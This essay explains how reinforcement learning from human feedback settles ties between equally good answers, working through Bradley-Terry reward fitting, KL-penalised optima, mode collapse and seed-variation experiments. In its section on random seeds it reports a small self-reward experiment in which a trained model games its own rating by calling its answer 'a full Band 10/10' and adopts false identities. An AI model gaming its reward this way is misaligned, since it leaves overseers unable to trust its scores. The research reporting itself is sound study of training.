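# How human feedback chooses among equally good solutions, and which preferences come in with the choice

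## Equally good answers, and how human feedback is turned into training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots. People compare responses to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the language model further to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The method is appealing because nobody has to write down what a good answer is. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and it is now one of several stages that turn a raw language model into a product.

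Most requests have more than one good answer, and the finished model has to give one of them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, prints two replies to a user who asks how to sleep better. An early language model gives three tips in one sentence: a regular bedtime, no caffeine in the later hours, and a dark, quiet bedroom. The richer reply has a title, a stated goal, two headed lists and a rule of thumb, and it contains advice that the short one lacks. If an editor cut it down to the same three tips, kept the headings and bullets, and added a sympathetic opening line, the two answers would tie on the standard "give correct, useful advice". Yet current models, as Lambert remarks, use lists and headings extensively, so something other than that standard must have led to the choice of format.

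When several different solutions fit a task and its score equally well, the task and score don't determine which one results. Researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the word its present use in the field. The paper starts from algebra, where a system with more unknowns than independent equations has many solutions and the equations give no reason to prefer one. Similarly, a machine-learning pipeline is underspecified when, with the model design and training data held fixed, it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data from the same source. If the pipeline selects only on that score, it returns an arbitrary one of these models. The model's behavior in use can then depend on "choices that are made for convenience", such as how its initial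 weights are set. In the paper's experiments, changing the random seed was enough to change that behavior.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes this as a gap between the information in a dataset and the information needed for the desired behaviour. If the birds in the training photographs all sit in trees, a model can get the labels right using either the bird or the leaves, and the photographs don't determine which it uses.

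D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a different failure, in which the data favour the wrong feature. Doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a diagnostic model came to rely heavily on the ink. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse. RLHF can turn the first problem into the second. The two sleep answers tie by the written standard, but the training uses people's recorded preferences, not that standard. If sixty judges in a hundred choose the bulleted version, a model that writes bullets scores better and has fitted its data correctly.

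### From two answers to a trained model

Training starts from a base model, which has learned from general text to continue whatever it receives and does not reliably answer questions. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers. OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, which Lambert treats as canonical, used about 10,000 examples for this stage, most of them written by people. The writers can influence which of several equally good answers the model favors before anyone compares answers. If their examples have bullets, the model learns to produce bullets. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, the starting point that later training keeps the new model close to.

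Next the developer takes a set of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT's reward model) and randomly samples two or more responses to each from the reference model. If that model uses bullets for sleep advice nine times in ten, both responses will have bullets in 81 per cent of pairs and both will be plain text in 1 per cent. Only the remaining 18 per cent will let a judge choose between the two formats. Lambert reports that developers commonly assume preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, so the starting model has this influence in most serious projects.

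The judges may be paid annotators, users or other models. Each comparison yields a preference label, a record that a judge preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. Developers ask for comparisons because scores are hard to give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two is more accurate or more concise. Whether a judge can record a tie depends on the form. Lambert shows a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle, and also the eight-point scale of some early work, which has no midpoint. The designer of the eight-point form forces an indifferent judge to choose 4 or 5, and the judge may do so for any reason or none. The developers then reduced the answers to a binary signal, so a reluctant 4 enters the training data as the same label as an emphatic 1.

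The labels train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The usual assumption about how scores relate to preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a one-point lead gives about 0.73. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising the sum of −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) over the dataset. If 60 of 100 judges prefer the bulleted sleep answer, the best-fitting lead is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. If the judges split evenly, the best-fitting lead is zero.

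That good outcome requires many labels on similar pairs. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so a forced choice between equal answers pushes their scores apart until another example pulls them back. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the standard loss often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, as if one side were clearly preferred. The paper adds a third outcome, "tie", to the model, along with a parameter for how readily ties occur, which keeps the gaps on tied pairs near zero. This only helps if the judges were able to report a tie.

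The reward model also generalises across topics. It is a neural network, usually a copy of the language model with a small scoring layer on top, and it learns which features chosen texts tend to have. If people choose bulleted answers about sleep slightly more often, the model can also score bulleted answers about tax slightly higher. What it learns also depends on which responses are paired. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the labels may teach a preference about format and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

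In the last step the developer trains the language model, π, to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the first term is the average score of the responses y that the model produces. The second term, the KL penalty, charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the reference model π_ref, and the developer sets its strength, β. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one leaves it freer to chase the score. When two answers have equal scores, only the penalty bears on the choice between them, and it favours leaving their relative odds as the reference model had them. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the labels, a method known as direct preference optimisation, but it solves the same problem and inherits the same labels.

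So a tie can break at every stage, and at most stages someone or something other than the judge determines how. It may be a writer of examples, the designer of a rating form, or an engineer picking a value for β, but quite often nobody makes the choice.

### Ties, trade-offs and errors nobody caught

In Lambert's original pair, before the editing, the longer answer gave more advice and the shorter one took less time to read. They were not tied, because a judge had to weigh one advantage against the other. This can look much like a tie, since the judge hesitates in both cases. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017), a philosophy paper, gives an argument that helps distinguish them. Suppose someone finds lemon sorbet neither tastier nor less tasty than apple pie, and the pie then gets enough whipped cream to make it definitely better than before. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally tasty, the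 improved pie must be tastier than the sorbet. But people can reasonably still favour neither, and in that case the original two were not equal.

We can do the same with responses. We improve the plain sleep answer a little, say by adding that alcohol also disturbs sleep, and check that the judge rates the new version above the old one. Then we compare the new version with the bulleted answer. If the original two were exactly equal, the judge will now prefer the improved one. If the judge still wavers, the two answers were good in different ways. Chang holds that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, while other philosophers think it is indeterminate which is better. Readers of preference labels don't need to settle this dispute, because on either account a small gain in quality won't decide the comparison, and the label will record how this judge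 happened to weigh brevity against completeness.

A judge may also be indifferent, or prefer the wrong answer, because one response contains an error that the judge can't see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and lists instructions, cultural context, time pressure and possible ambiguity as conditions under which people produce labels. When a response contains such an error, the other answer is better by the stated standard. Chang's test doesn't detect the error, since a judge can recognise the improvement and still miss the mistake. More time, a reference work or an expert will expose it.

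An even split in the labels is not enough to show that the judges have no preference. A hundred judges could split evenly because they are all indifferent, because they are all torn between two good qualities, or because they all missed the same error and guessed. It could also be that fifty firmly want bullets and fifty firmly don't. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two responses a score gap of zero in all of these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, when annotators differ, comparing two responses at a time cannot identify the underlying mix of preferences, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more.

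### Picking and choosing

A judge who finds two answers equally good but must name one as better has to pick rather than choose. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew this distinction in *Picking and Choosing*, a paper in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1977). They observed that formal theories of decision bring in indifference to complete the ordering of preferences and usually take it no further, and they thought it deserved more attention. As Sunstein summarises them in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when a difference in our preferences decides what we take, and we pick when our preferences are symmetrical and we take something anyway. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who may take only one candy from a bowl of identical candies. The guest has a reason to take a candy but not to prefer any particular one.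 She adds that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by the balance of reasons, not the size of the stakes.

Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, also distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, following a brute desire, and tossing a coin. Those distinctions matter for labels. A judge with a hunch that one answer is wrong may be responding to a real difference in quality, while a judge who tosses a coin adds noise that averages out over many comparisons. When a judge picks without a coin, something still causes the choice, and if the same cause affects many judges, their picks add up to a consistent preference in the labels.

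If a judge tends to pick whichever answer is on the left, the developer can cancel the effect by shuffling the positions. Shuffling doesn't help when a judge tends to pick whichever answer looks more like the ones they read every day, because the familiar look is part of the response itself. In both cases the reward model is trained on the judge's label, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats every label as a noisy measure of how good the response was, with no separate category for picks between equally good answers.

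### Four places a choice can come from

A finished model may answer in bullets where plain text would have served as well. One explanation is that the judges value bullets, in the sense that they would endorse the choice on reflection, perhaps because bullets let a tired reader find the one tip they need. Such a preference should hold steady when a researcher swaps the order of the answers, rewords the question or asks again a week later. Stability alone doesn't show that the judges endorse the preference, so better evidence comes from showing them their own record ("you took the bulleted version in eight of ten pairs with the same content") and asking whether they want a model to follow that rule. It may also be unclear whose value it is, since Lambert lists among the field's open questions whether professional crowd-workers follow the instructions or their own values. Keeping the workers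 and changing the instructions would help answer this.

Preferences that come from habit also pass the stability tests, so they are hard to tell from values. Someone who has read chatbot answers daily for years may choose the bulleted one because it looks the way they expect an answer to look. Rewording and reordering won't change this preference. But if habit is the source, the preference should weaken after the judge has spent some time with good plain answers, and it should differ between groups of people who are used to reading different things. It should also get little support when judges have to say whether they actually want it. If they notice the habit and still endorse it, it is hard to distinguish from a value, and perhaps we don't need to.

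The convenience behind a preference can be the judge's or that of whoever runs the collection. A worker with many comparisons left has a motive to favour whatever is quickest to check, such as a bulleted list. The developer's conveniences include the scale without a middle and the reduction of eight grades to two. If a preference fades or reverses when the labelling procedure changes but the judges and responses stay the same, that suggests it came from convenience. The change might be more time per pair, pay by the hour instead of by the item, or a button for ties. This evidence needs some care, because a new procedure can also create a preference. Lambert cites research on human-computer interaction in which the visual display of the options influenced what people preferred. A preference that appears under only one layout, old or new, probably doesn't reflect a value.

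Finally, there may be no human preference behind the choice. The reference model may already have written bullets before anyone gave feedback, or chance may have settled it during sampling or training. Near-even labels on pairs with matched content would suggest this, as would a reference model with the same tendency as the finished one. Repeating the training with new random seeds helps to separate the two explanations. If bullets appear every time, the starting model is the likelier source, and if they appear only in some runs, chance is. People did write most of the text from which a base model learns, and they used bullets in some of it for their own purposes, but in this case nobody compared the two sleep answers and preferred the one with bullets.

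## What the mathematics of training does to a tie

In the last step of RLHF, developers maximise the average score minus β times the KL penalty. This objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate what happens to two equally good answers in an idealised training run. The calculation needs only the two scores, the reference model's probabilities and β.

Take a single prompt and write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives response y. The KL penalty is the average of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over the model's own responses, so the objective is

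Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ],

with the sum running over all possible responses. Now define a distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for the score gives r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. If we substitute that into the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and we are left with

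β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first part doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective peaks only at π = π*. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) recommends thinking of penalised training as an attempt to match π*.

To compare two responses, divide one probability by the other. Z drops out:

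π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1, so the ideal trained model has the same odds as the reference model. This also holds when A and B are whole classes of responses, as long as every response in a class has the same score. Suppose the reference model writes sleep advice in bullets nine times in ten, and advice with and without bullets gets the same score. The ideal trained model then also uses bullets nine times in ten, whatever the value of β, even though no judge preferred them.

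*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that training with equal rewards never makes a rare good answer more likely relative to a common one, even if the penalty is weakened. In the paper's small simulations, the trained model never came to favour the rarer of two equally rewarded answers. Despite the paper's title, training with equal rewards preserves the reference model's balance between the answers, so the output ends up concentrated on one answer only if the reference model was already lopsided.

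### A small lean among the judges

A small imbalance in the ratings can turn a tie into a strong preference, though. Suppose a rating form without a "tie" button forces judges to choose between two equally good answers, and 55 in 100 choose A for some trivial reason. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points. At β = 0.1, the exponential is exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, so two answers that started equally likely end up at 88 to 12 in favor of A. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 55 and the split is 98 to 2.

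We can also write the factor as (0.55/0.45) raised to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 training raises the judges' odds to the tenth power. This would be the right way to combine ten independent pieces of evidence that each favour A by 55 to 45, but here the judges had only one preference, and it wasn't evidence of quality.

The reference model's odds still affect the result. The last column below gives the result when those odds are nine to one in favour of B.

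| β | Share of A, from an even start | Share of A, from a 10 per cent start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the last column, the winner changes between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05. It changes where the score gap equals β times the log of the reference odds, which here is at β = 0.20/ln 9, or about 0.09. GX-Chen and colleagues predicted such a crossing in a simulation with two good answers, a common one worth 0.75 points and a rarer one worth 1. Their formula put it at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained model switched from the common answer to the rarer one between 0.15 and 0.10. They describe β as a knob for choosing between high-scoring rare answers and lower-scoring common ones. When the answers are equally good, β determines whether the format follows the judges' accidental preference or the reference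 model's starting tendency, though the engineer probably sets β for other reasons.

When the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward produces an enormous difference in odds. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that a gap of 0.1 points at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, multiplies the odds by more than 10^43. A response with a probability of one in 10^43 is still possible, but in practice it will never appear. This undermines a proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof rests on the true premise that the reference model, and therefore the optimum, gives every response some probability, but nearly all of the optimum's probability can still fall on a few responses.

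The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score changes the optimum in the same way as halving β, so the values in the table apply to scores in Bradley-Terry units. A developer who rescales the rewards before training has to rescale β by the same factor.

Developers don't always choose β directly. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first team to apply RLHF to language models set a target for how far the model should move from its reference. During training, a controller raised β when the model had moved too far and lowered it when the model had not moved far enough. In such a run, how much training amplifies a 55 to 45 lean depends on how much of the target movement comes from other parts of the reward.

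Dymetman's formulas show this dependence. He considers a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and asks which β gives a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. The answer is about 0.23 if the base model is right 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. If it is already right 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't need to change, and β is infinite. Suppose the reward also includes 0.2 points for bullets, and the base model uses bullets in half its answers, whether right or wrong. The three trained models are then equally accurate, but they use bullets in 71, 61 and 50 per cent of their answers. The judges' preference for bullets is the same in each case, but a weaker base model needs a smaller β to reach 90 per cent, and a smaller β increases the effect of everything in the reward, including the points for bullets.

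### When the starting odds swamp the judges

At β = 1 and from an even start, the model reproduces the judges' 55 to 45 exactly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this kind of match as the goal, and study how standard training misses it. Without any penalty, they point out, a 51 to 49 majority is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. With a penalty, the model's probability of choosing A over B is

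p(A) = p_ref(A) · p_reward(A) / [ p_ref(A) · p_reward(A) + p_ref(B) · p_reward(B) ],

where p_ref is the reference model's split between the two and p_reward is the split that the scores imply after division by β. The result equals the judges' split only if β is 1 and the reference model is indifferent. No improvement to the reward model changes this, since the formula already assumes perfect scores. Replacing the KL divergence with other standard measures of distance doesn't remove the problem either.

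Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If 60 judges in 100 prefer plain text but the reference model uses bullets 99 times in 100, then at β = 1 the trained model's odds for bullets are 99 × (40/60), or 66 to 1, so it uses bullets more than 98 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues worry mainly about losing minority preferences, but in this example the majority's preference is almost entirely lost.

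To show that this matters in practice, the team sampled pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's split between the two responses was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's splits were spread much more evenly. The team isn't sure why but suspects length. Each added word multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so two texts of different lengths can have very different probabilities. If length is the explanation, we can infer little from this finding about formats or opinions. A format covers an enormous number of texts, so a model can divide its answers evenly between bullets and plain prose even when any two particular texts differ in probability by a factor of thousands.

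It's also debatable whether a model should match the judges' split when two answers are tied. A model that never expresses a political view held by 45 per cent of people has lost something. But if 45 per cent of judges chose the plain answer only because the form required a choice, there is no preference to reproduce, and the only problem with a 98 to 2 split in the model's answers is needless monotony.

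### A preference for the familiar

In the 55 to 45 example the judges' lean had no connection with what the reference model tends to write. Typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar and predictable text when quality is equal, does have one. *Verbalized Sampling* models it by splitting the score in two (plus some noise, which we can ignore here):

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y).

The first term is how useful the response really is. The second measures familiarity by the response's log-probability under a pretrained model, since a model trained to predict huge amounts of text should give high probability to typical text. The weight α sets how much familiarity adds to the score.

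Substituting this score into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r_true(y)/β ) · exp( (α/β) · log π_ref(y) ).

The last factor is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so we can combine it with the first:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp( r_true(y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among responses tied on true usefulness, the remaining exponential is the same for all of them and cancels, so their probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y)^γ. When α = 0, γ is 1 and training preserves the reference model's odds between them, as in the earlier result. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts the odds toward responses that were already more common under the reference model.

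In this example, a reference model produces one of ten equally funny coffee jokes 19 per cent of the time and each of the others 9 per cent of the time. α is 0.05, a number chosen only for illustration. At β = 0.05 the exponent is 2, and the most common joke's share rises to 33 per cent. At β = 0.01 the exponent is 6, and its share rises to 91 per cent, leaving about 9 per cent for the other nine jokes combined, though they are just as funny.

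Unlike a general fondness for bullets, this bias can never work against the reference model. A fixed gap in favour of a rare answer will overtake the reference odds once β is small enough. Typicality multiplies the log-odds by γ, which is positive, so whatever was the favourite stays the favourite at every β and only its margin changes. (If the judges preferred novelty, α would be negative, and a mild case of it would even out the jokes.)

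*Verbalized Sampling* reports positive estimates of α from real preference data, but they can't be put directly into the formula to find the size of the effect. The paper fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. If all responses are 200 tokens long, the average is the total divided by 200, so the fitted α must also be divided by 200. With a fitted α of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the correct exponent is γ = 1 + 0.5/(200 × 0.1) = 1.025, whereas using α without the conversion would give γ = 6. An exponent of 1.025 could still matter between two long texts whose probabilities are very far apart, but its effect is much smaller than that of an exponent of 6.

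Using the whole-response probability throughout would fix the units, but long answers would then count as unfamiliar just for being long, because every additional token lowers the probability. The simple exponent also requires that familiarity be measured by the reference model itself. If judges' sense of the familiar follows the base model instead of the fine-tuned reference model, the probabilities of tied responses are proportional to π_ref(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β), and the two factors may favor different responses.

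Nor does a positive α show whether the judges' taste for the familiar is a habit or a value.

### Training without a penalty

Lambert notes in *Course on RLHF and post-training* that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty. They train these models largely on problems where a program can mark each answer right or wrong, with a reward of 1 or 0. All correct answers therefore tie exactly, and without the penalty nothing in the objective distinguishes between them. Dymetman calls the objective flat, because a model that gives the same correct answer every time scores the same as one that varies its correct answers as much as the base model does.

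So the choice depends on the training algorithm. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a standard guarantee for a basic version of such training, that the model will learn to choose one of the best actions. When several actions are equally good, the proof has to track the sum of their probabilities, so it doesn't establish how the probability is divided among them.

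Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how it divides in a simple case. The model has one adjustable number for each possible answer, and the usual softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities p_i. Call a_i the advantage of answer i, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Under gradient ascent on the average reward, in infinitely small steps,

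d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j.

The factor p_i appears because the model learns from the answers it gives, so a common answer contributes more to the updates than a rare one. Two correct answers with the same reward have the same advantage a, so the right-hand side is a · (p_i − p_j). As long as the model still makes mistakes, a is positive, and the more common answer becomes more likely relative to the other. As it becomes more common, the two probabilities separate faster.

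Suppose the model gives one correct answer half the time, another 30 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer the other 20 per cent. The odds between the correct answers start at 5 to 3. Under the equation, they reach 3 to 1 when the wrong answer is down to 2 per cent, and a little over 9 to 1 when it is down to 0.1 per cent. The separation continues without limit but ever more slowly, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the error rate, which is shrinking towards zero. Collapse is therefore inevitable, as Sinha and colleagues say, if training never ends, but a developer who stops at 2 per cent errors would still see the second answer about a quarter of the time. Two answers with exactly equal probabilities would stay equal under the equation, but Sinha and colleagues point out that random initialisation and sampling noise break such a balance at once.

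They also built a small grid world with two end points of equal reward. The model could reach one by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained it with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of attempts and compares each one with the group's average, and added a bonus for varied behaviour. The model found both end points early on, but by the end of training nearly all its attempts went to the one with 35 paths. This happened because there were more ways to reach it, not because anyone preferred it. Something similar might favour an answer that a language model can phrase in many ways over an equally good one with a single natural wording, although the grid experiment doesn't show how strong that effect would be.

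GX-Chen and colleagues found that equal rewards leave the odds unchanged, but they were describing the final optimum with a penalty. Sinha's equation describes the path that training takes without one, so the two results don't conflict. The penalty changes the objective and therefore the optimum. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, ran GRPO on a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions. The policy kept both regions for every penalty weight β above zero that they tried.

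They mainly study a different kind of training, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer. The teacher gives more credit to attempts that resemble that answer, which is usually one of the common kind. They prove that here even the exact optimum can widen the gap between two equally correct answers. In the toy problem, the method settled on one region at every β. Other algorithms may favour variety. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) reports this bias for simple models in a setting with finitely many states. So how an exact tie is resolved can depend on which algorithm an engineer chose, quite possibly because it was fast or already installed.

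### Judges who want different things

The labels in the 55 to 45 example could come from judges who disagree firmly, rather than from one population with a slight lean, as the example assumed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the Bradley-Terry model does with such a mixture. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the judge is, the judge's mood, and whether the instructions asked for helpfulness or harmlessness.

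Their theorem is that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a judge drawn at random from the pool prefers it to another response. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores and the win rates put the responses in the same order.

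Suppose 100 judges compare three answers to the sleep question: one in plain text, one in bullets, and a version of the bulleted answer cluttered with needless headings. Sixty judges rank plain text first, bullets second and the cluttered version last. The other forty rank bullets first, the cluttered version second and plain text last.

| Response | Wins against plain | Wins against bullets | Wins against clutter | Average win rate |
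|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Bullets | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clutter | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Bullets get the highest score, even though a majority of judges prefers plain text in each head-to-head comparison. Bullets benefit from winning every comparison with clutter, which nobody ranks first. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these numbers puts bullets about 0.3 points ahead of plain text, as though 58 judges in 100 preferred bullets, when only 40 do. If the language model starts out equally likely to use either format, training at β = 0.1 makes it favour bullets over plain text by about 21 to 1.

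If the developer removes the cluttered answer from the comparisons, plain text wins 60 to 40, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. So the outcome depends on which answers are in the pool, and the reference model generates the pool. A model that mostly writes bullets will produce many bulleted answers of varying quality, and the good ones can easily add to their wins by beating the bad ones.

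Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for university applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. If the information is a slight nuisance to 80 users in 100, a loss of one unit each, and is worth ten units to each of the other 20, then including it has a total benefit of 200 and a total loss of 80. The labels still favour leaving it out by 80 to 20, because a comparison records only which answer a person prefers. Both groups' preferences may be sincere values, but the rule for combining them is a by-product of a convenient loss function rather than something either group values.

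The theorem assumes unlimited data, complete freedom in assigning scores, and equally frequent comparisons between all pairs. Real datasets satisfy none of these, so the ranking in practice will only resemble a Borda count. Even without those assumptions, a single score has to combine the preferences of people who disagree, using some rule.

### Inexact training and inexact scores

The formula for π* also assumes that the model can represent π* and that training finds it. Dymetman built a tiny example where the first assumption fails. The "texts" are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, which makes 9 of the 27 correct. The model can look back only one symbol, so it has no access to the first symbol when it writes the third. It can still get nearly everything right by repeating one symbol. At β = 0.2 it put 97 per cent of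 its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. The exact optimum would have kept the reference odds among all nine correct sequences, with about half the probability on the six other than 000, 111 and 222.

When Dymetman gave the model enough memory to represent the optimum exactly, ordinary gradient ascent still collapsed at small β. Early in training, the push towards correct answers was so strong that the model began repeating one of them before it could spread out over the others. Starting from a solution at a moderate β reduced the collapse a good deal, so the result depended on the path training took as well as on the optimum. Large language models have far more memory than this toy model, and it's hard to say how much of the problem carries over to them. But Dymetman's model collapsed even though the rewards were exactly equal and there were no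 judges, so we can't infer a preference from collapse.

Real training runs can also fall short of the 98 to 2 split that the formula predicts. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that developers rarely train to convergence, so a model tends to stay fairly close to its starting point even without an explicit penalty.

The scores themselves are also noisy. Suppose the judges are indifferent between two answers and the developer collects 100 labels on that pair. The split will rarely be exactly 50 to 50. The fitted gap has a standard deviation of about 2/√100, or 0.2 points, which is the gap from the 55 to 45 example. Chance alone will often produce a lean of that size, and training at β = 0.05 will turn it into 98 to 2. Reducing the typical error to 0.02 points would take 10,000 labels on that one pair. Developers instead rely on the reward model to generalise across pairs. This averages out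 the noise for features that recur often, such as bullets, but does much less for the choice between two particular jokes.

This makes it very hard to work backwards from a finished model. A model that uses bullets 98 per cent of the time could come from a reference model that used bullets half the time, a β of 1 and judges who preferred bullets by 98 to 2. It could also come from the same reference model, a β of 0.05 and judges who preferred bullets by only 55 to 45.

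## Training experiments in which the task score stays the same and the behaviour differs

To separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of the labels, researchers can train a set of models themselves. They keep the task or the feedback the same, change one other thing, and check whether models with similar scores behave differently.

### A new random seed

D'Amour and colleagues retrained models, changing only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices. The retrained models did about equally well on held-out data (fresh examples from the same source), so the team ran stress tests on them, using inputs designed to probe how a model reaches its answers. Some of these tests compare accuracy across groups, such as people with different skin types. Others use data that differs from the training data in a known way, such as photographs with added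 noise. Contrastive tests change one detail that shouldn't matter and check whether the output changes.

Some of the retrained models did well on a stress test and others did badly, depending on the seed. If the training data had favoured the wrong feature, as with the ink marks around skin lesions, all the models should have had much the same defect. The team found such differences in every application it tried, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Since nobody cares which seed a program uses, the differences can't reflect anyone's preference.

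Several members of that team later ran a similar experiment on reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained many of them on the same preference data. Some differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning on the labels, while others started from language models pretrained with different seeds. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when the team used one of them to train a language model, the others could score the new responses very differently. The scores differed more between reward models with different pretraining seeds, so the pretraining seed still affected how the models scored unfamiliar text, even after they were fine-tuned on the same labels.

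Combining the scores of several reward models reduced the problem, especially when their pretraining seeds differed. It didn't help with faults that all the models shared. On helpfulness data, for instance, they all favoured answers formatted as lists. Changing the seed shows which behaviours the data don't determine, but a preference for lists that appears under every seed probably comes from the data.

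Chance can affect the result much more when the reward has no criteria. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B. The model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9, and the rating was its reward. Zhong did 60 runs, 30 with each of two wordings of the rating request, all with the same prompts in the same order. The runs produced models that claimed human-like feelings, professed loyalty to the Party or wrote strings of hyphenated words. One gave itself high marks by describing its answer as "a full Band 10/10". Before training, the model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but some of the trained versions said they were Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China.

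The model doing the rating changed along with the model giving the answers, so these aren't sixty equally good solutions to a single task. Zhong also calls the work a toy project. Still, the 30 runs with the same wording differed only in their seed, and that was enough to produce quite different characters.

### The same labels on different base models

Developers rarely pretrain a model twice just to vary the seed, but they do choose between base models from different companies. This choice can affect what a reward model learns from the labels.

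*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This gives a complete ranking, so the results don't depend on which answers are sampled. In earlier work, members of the team had found that a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

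The question has no correct answer, and presumably very few labels in an ordinary preference dataset relate to it. So many rankings of love and freedom could fit the labels about equally well.

To measure the difference more broadly, Christian and colleagues used psychologists' lists of agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", which concern ties with others. They tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the prompt, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and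 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

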